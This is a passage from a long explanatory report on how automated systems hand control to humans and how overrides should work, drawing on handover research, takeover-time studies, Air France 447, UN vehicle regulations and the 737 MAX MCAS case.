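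Suppose the ferry's camera picks up 1,000 floating shapes in a season, and 20 of them are kayaks. An ordinary alarm sounds for 199 shapes, including 19 of the kayaks, so about one alarm in ten is real. A graded alarm could divide the same 199 alarms like this:

| Signal | Alarms | Kayaks | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Possible person" | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| "Likely person" | 49 | 16 | 33% |

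The detector is no better than before, but the master can now interrupt his other work for only 49 alarms and still reach 16 of the 20 kayaks. The risk is that he starts to ignore "possible" alarms. If the losses are the same as for the car that may have someone trapped underneath, the threshold for stopping is again 0.5%, so the ferry should stop by default even when an alarm has only a 2% chance of being real. The master can give priority to the "likely" alarms because the ferry will stop for the others anyway.

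The share of alarms that are real also changes with the traffic. On a sunny weekend with twice as many kayaks and the same amount of driftwood, about half of the "likely" alarms would be real instead of a third. Designers should check the grades against what the shapes turned out to be.

The transparency experiments give only indirect evidence for graded alarms, because participants studied uncertainty on a display rather than responding to an alarm. Showing uncertainty helped people choose plans but made no difference with the supply robot. The 2018 review also cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2014), in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed them down and increased their workload. When an operator has only a few seconds, two grades with clearly different sounds are probably as many as they can use. A percentage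 belongs on the screen for someone who has time to read it.

### What handovers between people show

People in dangerous jobs were handing over unfinished problems long before machines were. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) reviewed notes from 422 hours of earlier observation in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 handoff strategies and found 19 of them in at least one setting.

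In all four settings, the person leaving spoke face to face with the person arriving, who could ask questions. In 16 shift changes at mission control, eight of the 75 questions were attempts to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Controllers there also passed on what they thought of possible changes to the plan. One told his successor that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should, in his view, stay off during re-entry, so the successor could defend that view if someone reopened the matter.

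The ambulance dispatchers left out most vehicle locations because a map already showed them. They mentioned a location mainly when the map was wrong, and added things the map couldn't show, such as a broken stretcher. The ferry's message can likewise leave out the speed and heading shown on the master's instruments, unless the software detects signs that those readings may be wrong.

The researchers never saw anyone read the information back or go through it in the same order every time. This doesn't show that either habit is useless, because they were reusing notes taken for other purposes and didn't measure how well any strategy worked.

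A hospital study gives better evidence for a fixed structure. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) describes the introduction of I-PASS, a programme for resident doctors, in nine hospitals. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points. MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* gives the main results for 10,740 admissions.

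| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The last row helps rule out that the later patients were simply less ill, since unpreventable harm should then have fallen too. Starmer and colleagues found significantly fewer errors at six of the nine hospitals. The spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4, a difference that chance could explain. But each hospital was compared with its own earlier results, so something else that changed in the same period could have contributed to the improvement. The doctors also received a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer course, and senior staff observed their handovers, so we can't separate the effect of the structure from that of the training using this study.

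Better handovers don't always measurably improve patients' health. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022), Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues examined 705 written handovers and found that eight of nine elements had improved after 18 months. Readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. Those outcomes depend on much besides the handover, so they are a weak measure of errors in the hours after a shift change.

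Machines can use several features of I-PASS. A listener who hears the severity first knows how closely to attend, and the contingency plan serves the same purpose as the ferry's default and its time. A fixed order also lets the listener notice when something is missing, and software can follow it without training. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

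The conversation is much harder to carry over. A doctor with 2.5 minutes per patient can exchange about 375 words, while the ferry's master has time for perhaps 15 before he must start thinking about what to do. He can't question the software as he would a colleague, and he has no time to repeat the message back. Instead, the system can confirm his answer by showing "Passing left" as soon as he presses the button.

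A colleague also knows which events in a long list matter. Patterson and colleagues thought the automated logs of the time did not convey this, and recommended them as a supplement to a human handover. Current language models can summarise a log, but the designer still has to test whether the summary leaves out an event that the operator needs.

In Ohio State News' *Strategies could make for safer shift changes at hospitals*, Patterson says that someone who has worked on a problem for a while may have fixated on one solution, and that a new person can break that fixation. This is another reason to put failed attempts at the end of the message, so that the master can look at the shape before he hears how the software approached it.

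### Sound, sight and vibration

Even a well-written message is useless if the person doesn't notice it. A light works only if the operator is looking towards it, engine noise can cover a tone, and an operator who is standing can't feel a vibrating seat. US aviation rules therefore require warning and caution alerts to use at least two senses, according to Mavridou and colleagues. If a light goes unnoticed 20% of the time and a tone 5% of the time, both go unnoticed only 1% of the time, provided the two failures are independent and don't share a cause, such as the operator having left the room.

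Combining signals also makes people respond slightly faster. Yoon's experiment, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, compared mean takeover times for seven kinds of request.

| Signal | Driver on the phone | Driver watching a video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sight | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Sight and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Sight and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
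| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

On average, people responded about 0.3 seconds faster to pairs of signals than to single ones, and adding a third brought no further gain. A car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres in 0.3 seconds.

The slowest drivers may gain more than the average benefit. Among drivers watching a video, the standard deviation was 1.33 seconds with vibration alone and 0.80 with vibration and sight. Assuming a lognormal distribution as before, a rough estimate is that the slowest 1% need at least 6.9 seconds with vibration alone and at least 4.5 with both.

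Each channel also suits a different part of the message. Vibration or a tone can get the master's attention, and a tone reserved for undecided cases can convey the first line before anyone speaks. He can hear speech while watching the water, but he can't replay it if he misses a word. The screen should therefore repeat the spoken message and add the details and a picture of the shape.

### Messages while an agent waits

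The user of an AI agent often can't tell whether it is working or stuck. Joshi points out in the catalogue of agent harnesses that a thinking model and a dead server look the same on the screen. After a set silence (20 seconds in Crewroom, Joshi's own harness), Joshi recommends showing the user one plain line giving what the agent is waiting for, how long it has waited, when it will reconnect and how to cancel.

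The screen must show the time when the wait will end. When several limits apply, it should show whichever comes first. Crewroom had two limits on waiting for an overloaded server. It showed the user a ten-minute deadline, but a cap on retries ended the attempt after about 260 seconds. Someone who left at 3.00 and came back at 3.10, the displayed deadline, would have found that the agent had stopped trying shortly after 3.04.

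A harness also shouldn't guess when service will resume. An overloaded server may recover in seconds, a short rate limit lasts about a minute, and a used-up allowance blocks requests until the provider renews it, but all three can produce the same error code. Joshi's rule is to show a reset time only if the provider has stated one. The message "The provider has given no restart time" is less comforting than a guess, but it lets the user decide to switch to another model.

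When the wait ends without an answer, the last line should include an action the user can take. "Stream watchdog timeout" is accurate but useless to most people. "The model didn't answer, and your work is saved. Press Retry or choose another model" takes a few seconds to read and gives the user a choice they can make. The harness must have saved the work before it shows this message.

A countdown to a human decision also has to end early enough to leave time to carry out the decision. If the ferry's rudder takes two seconds to respond to a button, the countdown should reach zero two seconds before the rudder must move.

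### The ferry at three time scales

The time available depends on when the ferry detects the obstacle. In fog, the camera may pick up the shape at 50 metres, which leaves 2 seconds before the ferry has to stop. At dusk, the ferry has 30 seconds. On a clear afternoon, the harbour radar may report a small boat adrift 3 kilometres ahead at 14:10, ten minutes before the deadline.

| Time left | Poor message | Better message |
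| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | "Warning: object classification confidence is below threshold. Please select an action." | "Stopping. Hold on." |
| 30 seconds | "An unidentified object is ahead. Radar and camera results differ, and the searchlight has not helped. What would you like to do?" | "Object ahead, no decision. Stopping in thirty seconds. Steer, or press left or right." |
| 10 minutes | "Routing conflict. Attention required within 10 minutes. See log." | "No decision yet on a small boat adrift 3 km ahead. The ferry will stop at 14:20 unless you choose a route. Press north or south, or steer. The boat is drifting east at about 1 knot. We don't know if anyone is aboard. It didn't answer radio calls at 14:07 and 14:09." |

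The poor message takes 4.4 seconds to speak, so with 2 seconds left it would end after the ferry had begun to stop. The better one takes 1.2 seconds and should also go to the passengers, who can at least grab a rail. It leaves out the master's options, the doubts about the shape, and that the software hasn't decided. The master has no time to decide either, and inviting him to choose might make him pull at the wheel during the stop. The omitted details can appear on the screen once the ferry is slowing down.

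The poor message for the 30-second case contains only true and relevant facts, but it takes 8.8 seconds without mentioning the stop, the deadline or the buttons. The better version takes 5.6 seconds, which leaves the master about 24 of the 30 seconds. "Kayak or driftwood, movement unknown" is shown on the screen instead, next to the picture and a running countdown. The better version leaves out the failed searchlight because the master can see the beam himself and there is no time to try it again.

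With ten minutes left, the master can read all five parts of the message. It includes the radio calls because he might otherwise spend two minutes repeating them. It gives the deadline as a clock time because "within 10 minutes" would be wrong if he read it four minutes later. The radar readings and the routes that the software rejected stay behind a button, since he can choose a route without them. If he still hasn't answered at 14:19:30, the system should switch to the 30-second message.

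## Transferring control

When the ferry's master hears that the software has no decision, he chooses to steer. The automatic steering has been holding the rudder 5° to port to keep the ferry straight in a crosswind, while the idle wheel has stayed centred. If the system lets go as he takes hold, the rudder will swing back to the middle and the bow will turn downwind while he is looking for a kayak. The ferry would then go off course even though he responded in time and used the right control.

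Process engineers avoid this jolt with *bumpless transfer*, in which the idle control follows the active one so that both have the same setting at the moment of the switch. On the ferry, a small motor would turn the master's wheel along with the rudder. When he took over, the wheel would already be 5° to port, and he could tell from its position how much rudder he needs to counter the wind.

### Seven steps

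The switch is one of seven steps in a transfer. The last column of the table lists what a designer might find in the ferry's records when a step has failed.

| Step | On the ferry | What can go wrong | How it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | A tone and a spoken message | It comes too late | Violent steering straight after the transfer |
| Acknowledgement | The master presses a button and the tone gets quieter | He presses it to stop the noise | Presses within half a second, before he looks up |
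| Readiness check | A camera checks that he is at the wheel and watching the water | He is looking but hasn't understood | A passed check, then a turn the wrong way |
| Transfer | His wheel starts to move the rudder | The two settings differ | A jump in the rudder angle |
| Confirmation | A voice announces "You have control" and a lamp changes colour | Both steer, or neither does | Opposing commands, or several seconds with none |
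| Support | The software softens extreme turns for a while | He relies on it or fights it | Steering gets worse when the support ends |
| Return | He presses "auto" and waits for the system to accept | He lets go too early | An idle wheel while the system is off |

Pressing the button proves only that the master heard the tone, so it shouldn't transfer the steering. If he presses it and then does nothing, the tone should grow louder again.

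It is difficult to check whether a driver is ready to take over, because a camera can record where the driver looks but not what the driver has understood. A small, correct action is better evidence. If the software keeps steering until the driver has turned the wheel slightly in a sensible direction, there is at least some evidence that the driver has seen what is ahead.

To confirm a transfer of control, many pilots use a three-part exchange: "You have control", "I have control", "You have control". Without the last part, the pilot who has just taken the controls can't be sure that the other heard the reply and let go. A machine can complete the exchange with a lamp, provided that the lamp shows who is actually moving the rudder, not just which button someone pressed.

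Handing control back to the system can fail even when the operator does everything right. For example, if a ship's master steers around a kayak and presses "auto" while sunset glare still obscures the camera's view, the system may accept control and then request help again twenty seconds later. The system should accept control only after the cause of its original request has cleared, and if it refuses, it should state the reason.

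### Holding the wheel and steering well

Takeover time ends at the first deliberate input, but steering takes much longer to settle. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds had drivers in a simulator take back control from an automated car. The automation switched off at regular intervals for some drivers, and for others after they had looked away from the road for a certain time. Both groups needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about a kilometre.

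When the automation switched off because drivers had looked away, their gaze also stayed erratic for a while. When it switched off at regular and therefore predictable intervals, they looked at the centre of the road more steadily and, after about ten seconds, steered better. Handing back control every few minutes would be impractical in a real car, but the comparison suggests that drivers do better when they know a transfer is coming.

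How dangerous unsettled steering is depends on how much room the car has. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres on each side. If its position is normally distributed around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, it is over a line about 0.14% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, it is over a line 4.6% of the time, more than thirty times as often. This increase may not matter on an empty road, but it does when the car is beside a lorry.

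Later experiments also found that drivers can respond quickly but control the car poorly. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over. Those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. In *Is Take-Over Time All That Matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) found that drivers who had been reading or watching a video were hardly slower to get ready to steer, but then strayed further from the centre of the lane. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) found that distracted drivers first looked at the mirror and the speedometer up to five seconds later than people who had been driving all along.

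The car may also handle differently than when the driver last steered. Russell and colleagues (2016) tested this at Stanford on a track, using a real car whose steering response they could alter. Drivers who took over after a change steered differently until they had adjusted. A change in speed has the same effect, for example when someone last steered at 50 km/h in town and takes over at 120 km/h on a motorway.

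A designer who counts a takeover as successful when the driver first turns the wheel stops measuring too early. The records should cover at least the following minute and include lane position, hard braking and glances at the mirrors. The takeover request should also come well before a difficult stretch of road. If a driver takes 6 seconds to respond and another 40 to steer steadily, the request must come about 1.3 kilometres before narrow lanes at roadworks when the car is travelling at 100 km/h. If it came only 500 metres before, the driver would reach the narrow lanes after 18 seconds, still steering unsteadily.

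### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. About eight minutes after the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings were no longer reliable. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed in its final report of 2012.

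| Time after the autopilot switched off | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | The co-pilot in the right seat announces that he has the controls |
| The next seconds | He struggles with the roll and pulls the nose up |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft nears 38,000 feet and is stalling |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | The other co-pilot takes control; his colleague takes it back almost at once without a word |
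| Just after that | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

Everyone on board died. The probes were blocked for only about a minute, and the aircraft could have flown on safely at its existing thrust and attitude.

The confirmation seemed to work at first, since a pilot announced within a second that he had control, but neither man had yet worked out what had failed. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but none of the messages displayed in the cockpit stated this plainly. No system checked whether the pilot was ready to take over, and the handover could not have been delayed until he was.

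The aircraft's handling changed at the same moment. Because the flight computer had lost its speed data, it switched to a mode that lacked the usual stall protection and made the aircraft more sensitive in roll. So a pilot with little practice in flying by hand at that height had to take over an aircraft that handled differently from when he last flew it.

Ninety seconds later, it was unclear who was flying. Airbus sidesticks are not mechanically linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. When both move their sticks, the computer adds the two commands, so one pilot pushing fully forward and the other pulling fully back would cancel each other out.

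This crew was only partly "out of the loop", the term writers on automation often apply to it. Both men were awake, had been discussing the storms ahead and had turned slightly to avoid one of them. They were following the flight but not handling the aircraft, and watching the weather didn't prepare them to fly it manually. The abrupt transfer alone doesn't explain the crash, because the BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost their speed readings, and none of those crews crashed. It put much weight on startle and on the pilots' lack of training for this failure at high altitude. Designers can't assume that every crew will have that training, but they could have made the message clearer.

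### All at once or gradually

An all-at-once transfer has the advantage that exactly one party is in control at any time. The disadvantage is that the person gets the whole task when they are least able to do it. In a gradual transfer, the system's share shrinks as the person's grows. A simple version mixes the two commands:

steering angle = a × (system's command) + (1 − a) × (person's command),

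where *a* falls from 1 to 0 over several seconds. If the driver starts a little clumsily, the system's share dampens the mistake.

The formula can also produce a command that neither party would choose. Suppose the system steers 4° left to avoid an obstacle ahead and the driver steers 4° right. When *a* is 0.5, the wheels point straight at the obstacle. If the driver hasn't begun to steer, the car has half the steering it needs. On a bend with a 500-metre radius at 100 km/h, it would be about 1.5 metres off its line after two seconds.

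One remedy is to let the driver and the system act on the same physical steering wheel. In *haptic shared control*, the system applies a force that the driver can feel and overpower. *Haptic Shared Control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2012) discusses this as a way to shift authority smoothly. If their steering inputs conflict, the driver feels the resistance immediately, whereas blending the inputs in software would hide the conflict. But if the wheel moves by itself, the driver may conclude that the car is still in charge and loosen their grip. Even a gradual transfer of force therefore needs a definite moment when responsibility passes to the driver. Until the indicator lamp changes to mark that moment, the system must be able to drive the car without help.

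Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, want the UN's new rules for automated driving to require a gradual transfer of control. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN working papers, their September 2026 proposal would make the system keep the car safe until the transfer is complete and reduce its control as the user takes over. The system could increase its control again if the car began to respond unsafely. This would catch some bad takeovers, but drivers who have just felt the system reduce its control may not expect it to increase again, so whether the proposal works well depends on how clearly the car announces the change.

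A transfer can also wait until the vehicle has stopped. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, including some with a driver's seat and a manual mode. In its original wording, such a vehicle may change between automated and manual driving only at a standstill. The driver can then adjust the seat and look around before setting off, as in an ordinary car. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 and adapted several definitions. Waiting for a standstill solves the problem of steering after takeover, but only for a car that can always stop safely by itself.

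### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, covers cars that let the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. It has been in force since January 2021 in countries that apply it, including Japan and the EU countries. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h on suitable motorways.

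The regulation calls the takeover request a *transition demand*. The procedure is as follows:

1. While driving itself, the car keeps checking that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and at least two signs, such as blinking or moving the head, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds.
2. If the car detects an unplanned event or a failure that it can't handle, it issues the transition demand immediately. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds.
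3. The car keeps driving. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds if the driver hasn't responded.
4. The driver can take over by holding the wheel, provided that the car confirms they are attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. A deliberate override at the controls can also end the automated driving.
5. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, at the earliest ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

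At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². For a planned exit, the car must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres beforehand, about 19 seconds before it would come to rest. The ten seconds keep the driver from losing the car's help too soon, but they are much shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in Merat's study needed to steer steadily. The regulation partly allows for this gap by letting the car provide some steering support that gradually fades after the handover.

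A driver can pass the attentiveness test without knowing what is happening. Someone who looks up from a film, looks ahead and grips the wheel may pass within two seconds. Vogelpohl's result suggests that they may not have looked in the mirror by then. The test is therefore better at preventing a handover to a sleeping driver than to a confused one.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26, which have largely the same technical requirements. Both cover cars with or without a human ready to take over. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, explains that ADSF-1 systems need a *fallback user*, a person who resumes control when asked, while ADSF-2 systems do not.

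An ADSF-1 system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is missing or doesn't respond, the car must reach a *mitigated risk condition*, formerly called the minimal risk condition.

The new rules also prescribe less than Regulation 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer can therefore adapt the transfer to its own car. An authority approving the transfer should ask for the slowest drivers' results as well as the average, and for a measure of how well drivers control the car after taking over.

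The changes proposed by the four countries and ETSC reveal where they think the adopted texts are unclear or too weak:

| Step | Proposed change |
| --- | --- |
| Request | An early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the transfer |
| Warning | A visual signal plus a sound or vibration would continue throughout, and grow stronger if the user did not re-engage |
| Distraction | The car would switch off its own films and games when the transfer begins |
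| Readiness | Being in a position to use the controls would replace touching the wheel; the user would also have to respond appropriately |
| Too little time | The car would seek a mitigated risk condition instead of attempting a transfer |
| Failed transfer | The car would tell the user promptly that it had ended the transfer, and why |

Asking for an appropriate response is the most valuable of these proposals because it tests more than posture and gaze. But the proposal doesn't specify what response manufacturers should expect on a straight, empty road, where a competent driver barely moves the wheel. Switching off the car's own screen is easy and helps, but it doesn't stop the driver from using a phone. The working group had these proposals on its agenda for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, and they are not yet part of the rules.

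Regulation 185 was still a draft after the June vote, according to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. It becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so it can't enter into force before about 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported at the time of the vote that the rules would take effect in roughly a month.

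GTR 26 belongs to a separate agreement, whose members include the United States and China, and has no direct effect on car makers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must notify the forum if it finds that it can't. China has reported working on a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions of its own, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

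| Rule | The person's part | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 157 | Must take over on demand | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Doesn't drive while the system is driving | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Fallback user for ADSF-1 only | Not in force before about 30 January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | Fallback user for ADSF-1 only | Adopted; takes effect through national law |

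### Cars that still need a driver

Few private cars have let the driver look away from the road. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot on the S-Class and the electric EQS, at up to 95 km/h in Germany, and BMW offered Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series at up to 60 km/h. Both systems rely on the driver to respond to a takeover request. The category may be shrinking, since Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, according to press reports in January 2026.

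Far more cars on sale in 2026 have systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. The driver must be ready to take over at any moment, whether or not the car requests it. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems in Europe and elsewhere, the system assists the driver but does not replace them, so responsibility never passes to the car (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). Someone who owns one of these cars and rents one with Drive Pilot may easily confuse the two duties, because both cars steer themselves on the motorway.

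### Doing without the human fallback

Regulation 157 already requires a car to stop by itself when the driver doesn't respond. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the car should do so every time instead of asking the driver to take over. Once a car can reach a safe stop without help, a rushed human takeover adds a new way to crash. It also relies on the skill of people who drive less and less, as Bainbridge warned. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls prolonged monitoring followed by split-second intervention "a recipe for disaster". He was criticising assisted driving, where the driver must watch the road all the time, but a driver who has been allowed to watch a film knows even less about what is on the road.

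Stopping an automated system has its own dangers, which a person can avoid if given enough time to take over. Suppose that 10,000 stops in a motorway lane lead to an average of 5 collisions with other vehicles, 10,000 rushed takeovers lead to 10 crashes, and 10,000 takeovers with a minute's notice lead to 0.5. With these invented figures, the car should stop in an emergency but ask the driver to take over when it can detect the problem a minute ahead, and a ban on all takeovers would rule out the safest of the three options.

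Removing the driver may also just move the handover to a remote operator. Robotaxi companies still have staff who respond to the cars' requests for help, and if they steer remotely, they face the same transfer with a network delay added. The EU's 2022 rule avoids this by limiting what operators may do, whether they are on board or remote. They may ask the vehicle to stop, confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes at a standstill, or have it move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h after an emergency stop. The vehicle controls the steering and braking throughout.

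When an operator tells the vehicle where to go and the software does the driving, human judgement still guides the vehicle, but nobody has to take the wheel suddenly. The arrangement is weakest when the software makes an error it doesn't detect, because it then sends the operator no request for help. And if the software can't carry out the operator's instruction safely, nobody in the car can take over. A driver might catch an undetected error, but only while watching the road, and the main selling point of these cars is that the driver doesn't have to.

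## Building an override that works

When software makes a mistake that it doesn't detect, a person has to override it unasked, at a moment the designer can't predict.

Suppose a keeper supervises an automatic canal lock from a hut. The lock is emptying, and the water is falling by 1 centimetre a second, when a boat's mooring rope jams. Once the rope is taut, the boat will tip over if the water drops another 25 centimetres. The valves take 10 seconds to close, and the water falls about 5 centimetres in that time. The keeper therefore has about 20 seconds after the rope goes taut to notice it and press the button that closes the valves.

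What the button does matters as much as how soon she presses it. If it only cuts the power, the motors stop, but the valves stay open and the water keeps falling.

### Five kinds of override

| Kind | What the keeper does | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Closes the valves until she tells the lock to continue | The lock resumes by itself after a minute |
| Stop | Ends the emptying, so that the lock needs a fresh start | The power goes off with the valves open |
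| Veto | Forbids the gates to open before they move | The lock tries again five seconds later |
| Correct | Halves the speed at which the water falls | The software recalculates the speed and overwrites hers |
| Replace | Works the valves by hand | The crank is too stiff to turn in time |

The keeper has to be able to reach all five in time, and so needs a button on the lockside as well as in the hut. A veto has the tightest time limit, because it is useless once the gates have begun to move.

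The system also has to confirm that the override worked. As with the lamp on the ferry, the signal should depend on what the machine is doing, in this case the measured position of the valves. If a valve has jammed half open, the operator needs to know at once, while there is still time to cut the rope.

An override should last until the person releases it. Safety standards for machinery require an emergency stop button to stay pressed in until someone resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. Likewise, when a person corrects a value, the software shouldn't replace the correction with its own value at the next calculation.

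A lock keeper will hesitate to use an override that stops more than it needs to. Suppose a tipped boat counts as a loss of 1,000, and her only button halts every lock on the canal, for a loss of 50. If the button always prevents the accident, pressing it is worthwhile only when the chance of an accident is above 5%. If she also has a button that pauses a single lock, for a loss of 1, pressing that one is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.1%, so she can use it when a rope looks tight. She still needs the larger button for faults that affect all the locks.

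The override must also leave the system in a safe state, which is hardest when it interrupts a task halfway. IF, a design studio that publishes patterns for digital services, recommends letting people stop, remove or "snooze" an AI feature. It warns that the moment of takeover can add risk, and that users may have to retrace their steps to a point before the failure. For example, if someone stops an AI agent that has renamed half the files in a folder, other programs may find a mix of old and new names. The stop should therefore restore the old names or at least list the changed files.

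### Hard and soft limits on pilots

Some machines also limit what the operator may command, and the designer has to decide whether the operator can override those limits. Airbus and Boeing chose differently for their fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, the computers of an A320 won't bank the aircraft beyond 67°, put more than 2.5 g on the wings, or raise the nose far enough to stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing uses soft limits. On a 777, the control wheel becomes heavier beyond 35° of bank, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

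The strongest argument for hard limits is the case of an aircraft heading for a mountain. An Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will produce about the steepest climb the aircraft can manage without stalling. A Boeing pilot has to find that climb by feel, when fear makes people pull too hard or too little.

Soft limits are better when exceeding the limit is the lesser evil. The structure of an airliner must withstand one and a half times its design load, so a wing with a limit of 2.5 g should survive 3.5 g, perhaps with damage. An aircraft diving at 30° and 200 metres a second loses about 350 metres of height if it pulls out at 2.5 g and about 210 metres at 3.5 g. A pilot 300 metres above the ground would choose the damage. The China Airlines 747 that fell out of the sky in 1985 pulled around 5 g during its recovery and landed with bent wings. (A hard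 limit on bank might, however, have prevented the roll that started the dive.)

A hard limit also depends on the sensors behind it. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third, correct reading and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick well back. To disable the protection, they had to switch off part of the air data system, which isn't an obvious fix for a nose-down command. The crew of Air France 447 had the opposite problem of losing their stall protection.

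Stalling is still the best candidate for a hard limit, because hardly any emergency calls for a stall. The load limit is a weaker candidate, since a pilot may have a good reason to exceed it. In either case, the crew needs a simple way to switch off a limit that is acting on false data.

### How MCAS undid the pilots' override

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could move the tailplane against the pilots' wishes. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was there to make the control column feel heavier at high angles of attack, as US rules require. The larger engines had made it feel too light in some situations that airliners rarely enter. According to a review by the FAA (2020), the original version worked like this:

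1. If one sensor reported a high angle of attack while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the tailplane to push the nose down. It moved it at 0.27° a second, by up to 2.5°, which took a little over nine seconds.
2. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control wheel.
3. When the pilot released the switch, the software reset itself.
4. Five seconds later, if the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS gave another full command, starting from wherever the tailplane then was.

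A pilot who reversed only 2° of each 2.5° command would leave half a degree uncorrected each time. After five rounds, the tailplane would be 2.5° out of place, the same as if one full command had gone uncorrected. The thumb switch met most of the requirements for an override because it was within immediate reach and worked at once, but its effect lasted only five seconds.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that was 21° out of alignment. According to flight recorder data in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the crew countered the first two MCAS commands and then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. They then retracted the flaps, probably without knowing they had disabled MCAS. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every command,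 but the last few only partly, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS.

A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on the previous flight. They turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could handle it using existing procedures. But that crew had help from a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, so the flight was poor evidence about an average crew of two. The FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure and kept the aircraft flying.

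### What the crews had to recognise

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise unwanted tailplane movement, correct it with the thumb switch and use the cutout switches if it continued. To test how pilots responded, Boeing moved the tailplane in a simulator as MCAS would, but did not simulate the failed sensor that could cause the movement.

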